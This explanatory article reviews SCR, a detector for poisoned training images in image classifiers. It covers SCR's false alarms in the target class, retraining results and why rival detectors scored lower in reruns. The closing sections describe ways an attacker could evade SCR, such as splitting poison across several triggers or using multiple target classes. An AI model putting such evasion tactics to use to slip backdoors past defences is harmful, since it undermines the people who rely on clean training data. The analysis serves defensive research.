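Scoring by length fails because the length mixes the trigger's effect with thousands of unrelated variations. Suppose the 8,192 numbers in a clean residual vary independently with variance 1. The squared length then averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of 128, and a trigger that shifts the residual by 10 raises that average by only 100. Along the direction of the shift, the same trigger moves the image by ten standard deviations. Real residuals are correlated, so the numbers would differ, but the problem remains.

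Yang and colleagues explain that false alarms rise without class screening because SCR finds a direction in the residuals of every class. In a clean class, this direction reflects accidental patterns in the training images, so they score higher along it than the trusted images, which were not used to choose it. As a result, about half of the clean class's training images exceed the threshold.

SCR also worked with other architectures. Across four networks and three datasets, its average TPR never fell below 98.9%, and its average FPR stayed below 2%.

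### The cost to the target class

SCR's published false positive rates are low across the whole training set, but the false alarms should fall mainly in the one class that passes the screening. On CIFAR-10, the average rate of 1.96% comes to about 960 clean images, or about a fifth of a class of 5,000. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where each class has 500 images, the average rates come to about 210 and 230 clean images. SCR may therefore discard more than two fifths of the clean images in the target class on those two datasets.

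TaCT gave the highest rates. On CIFAR-10, SCR flagged 5.94% of the clean images (about 2,900) along with 998 poisoned ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it flagged about 560 clean images. The target class contains only 500, so in some runs SCR must also have flagged images in clean classes.

This may be acceptable for a defender who plans to delete the flagged images. Yang and colleagues retrained a network on the data SCR had cleaned and compared it with two others. For the first, they removed exactly the poisoned images, which no real defender could do. For the second, they removed randomly chosen images, as many from each class as SCR had removed.

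| After retraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, random removal | 93.56% | 66.52% | 59.59% |
| Attack success rate, SCR | 0.54% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Attack success rate, exact removal | 1.11% | 0.20% | 1.12% |
| Accuracy on the target class, SCR | 92.95% | 86.33% | 85.78% |
| Accuracy on the target class, exact removal | 95.26% | 89.89% | 88.22% |

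SCR removed the backdoor in practice, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of exact removal, but accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower. Differences of a few points in a single class may be partly chance. A network trained on the original clean data scored lower on the target class than the one trained after exact removal, by as much as 6.2 points on Tiny ImageNet, and nothing in the method explains why.

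### Why the rivals scored lower than in their own papers

Yang and colleagues ran all the other detectors themselves, and several did much worse than their developers had reported. The table compares average TPRs on CIFAR-10. The developers' figure for FLARE covers its eight attacks with a single target class.

| Detector | Developers' tests | Poisoned share of the training set | Clean images | Yang and colleagues' tests |
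|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 99.8% | 10% | none | 41.3% |
| PSBD | 99.4% | mostly 10% | 2,500 | 74.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 99.1% | 5% | 2,500 | 83.2% |
| AGPD | 96.7% | 10%, or 5% for clean-label attacks | 100 | 71.2% |

Yang and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 5% of CIFAR-10, so the detectors had fewer poisoned images to find. FLARE flags the more stable of two clusters. In three of the attacks it missed on CIFAR-10, it flagged between 9.3% and 9.9% of the clean images, about the size of one of the ten classes. In several misses on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it flagged about 1% and 0.5% respectively, which also matches the size of one class. With so little poison in the data, FLARE had probably flagged a compact clean class instead of the poisoned group.

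The choice of attacks also affected the results. PSBD's average on CIFAR-10 is low because it detected almost none of the poison in two clean-label attacks and 14% in a third. On the other nine attacks, it detected an average of 96.9%, close to what Li and colleagues had found. AGPD detected none of the poison in three clean-label attacks and an average of 94.3% in the eight attacks that change labels. The rerun's results are therefore fairly close to the developers' for the kinds of attack they had tried, at least on CIFAR-10.

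The amount of clean data probably explains some of the gap for SAM-Beatrix. Zhang and colleagues gave it 250 clean images per class and reported that it caught all the TaCT images and 95.5% of the slightly warped ones. With 30 clean images per class, Yang and colleagues measured 91.0% and 63.7%. Their TaCT test also used less poison, but both teams' warping tests poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and used a ResNet-18. For hidden patterns that differ between images, the two teams got almost the same results, 98.9% and 99.5%, so the effect of the smaller reference set must depend on the attack.

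AGPD's decline on Tiny ImageNet is harder to explain. With 10% of the data poisoned, Yuan and colleagues averaged 99.9% there using only ten clean images per class. With 1% poisoned, Yang and colleagues found that AGPD detected none of the images poisoned with a faint overlay or the hidden patterns. Yet on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues had measured a TPR of about 90% under most attacks with only 0.5% poisoned. The larger number of classes, the network or the way Yang and colleagues ran the detector could be responsible.

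In each of these papers, the developers' method beat the existing detectors, but a later team that tested it with different attacks found it weaker. SCR's lead over the next best average is large, between 12.8 and 31.1 points, and Yang and colleagues repeated every setting ten times. But they posted the paper only on 19 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the tests. A useful next step would be to test SCR with the attacks and settings in which its rivals did best.

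### Attacks the design does not cover

SCR assumes that the attacker has a single target class, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. Its class screening is the obvious weak point because, like SCAn's, it compares each class with the median.

Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD on attacks with many target classes. AGPD calculates how much each activation affects the score of the image's label and treats these values as a direction. The directions are more spread out in a poisoned class than in a clean one. AGPD normally flags a class whose spread is unusual compared with the others, but uses a fixed limit if none stands out. It caught 97.3% and 98.1% of the poisoned images in two all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, and averaged 97.4% when five of the ten classes were targets. SCAn, which has no such limit, caught none in any of these tests. SCR could use a similar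 fixed limit, perhaps based on the shifts among trusted images, but the limit would need careful calibration because SCR raises false alarms without class screening.

The number of trusted images needed also grows with the number of classes. Thirty per class means 300 images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. For the last two, that is 6% of the training set. A face dataset with only a handful of images per person could not supply thirty per class.

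SCR's baseline does not require all classes to vary alike, but those trusted images must include the rarer kinds of picture in each class. If baby photographs make up 2% of one person's images, thirty trusted images drawn at random have a 55% chance of containing none. SCR then cannot rebuild the baby photographs, and their residuals may share a shift, as those of poisoned images do.

An attacker who knows about SCR could also try to break up the shared shift, for example by dividing the poisoned images among several triggers. If two equal groups of poisoned images shift by 10 in perpendicular directions, a single fitted shift lies between them, and each image scores only about 7.1 along it. With four such groups, the score falls to 5. The attacker would still have to find triggers that move the representations in different directions, without having control over training, and the network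 would have fewer images from which to learn each trigger. None of the attacks in the main comparison was designed to break up the shift, although the paper covers an adaptive attack in an appendix.
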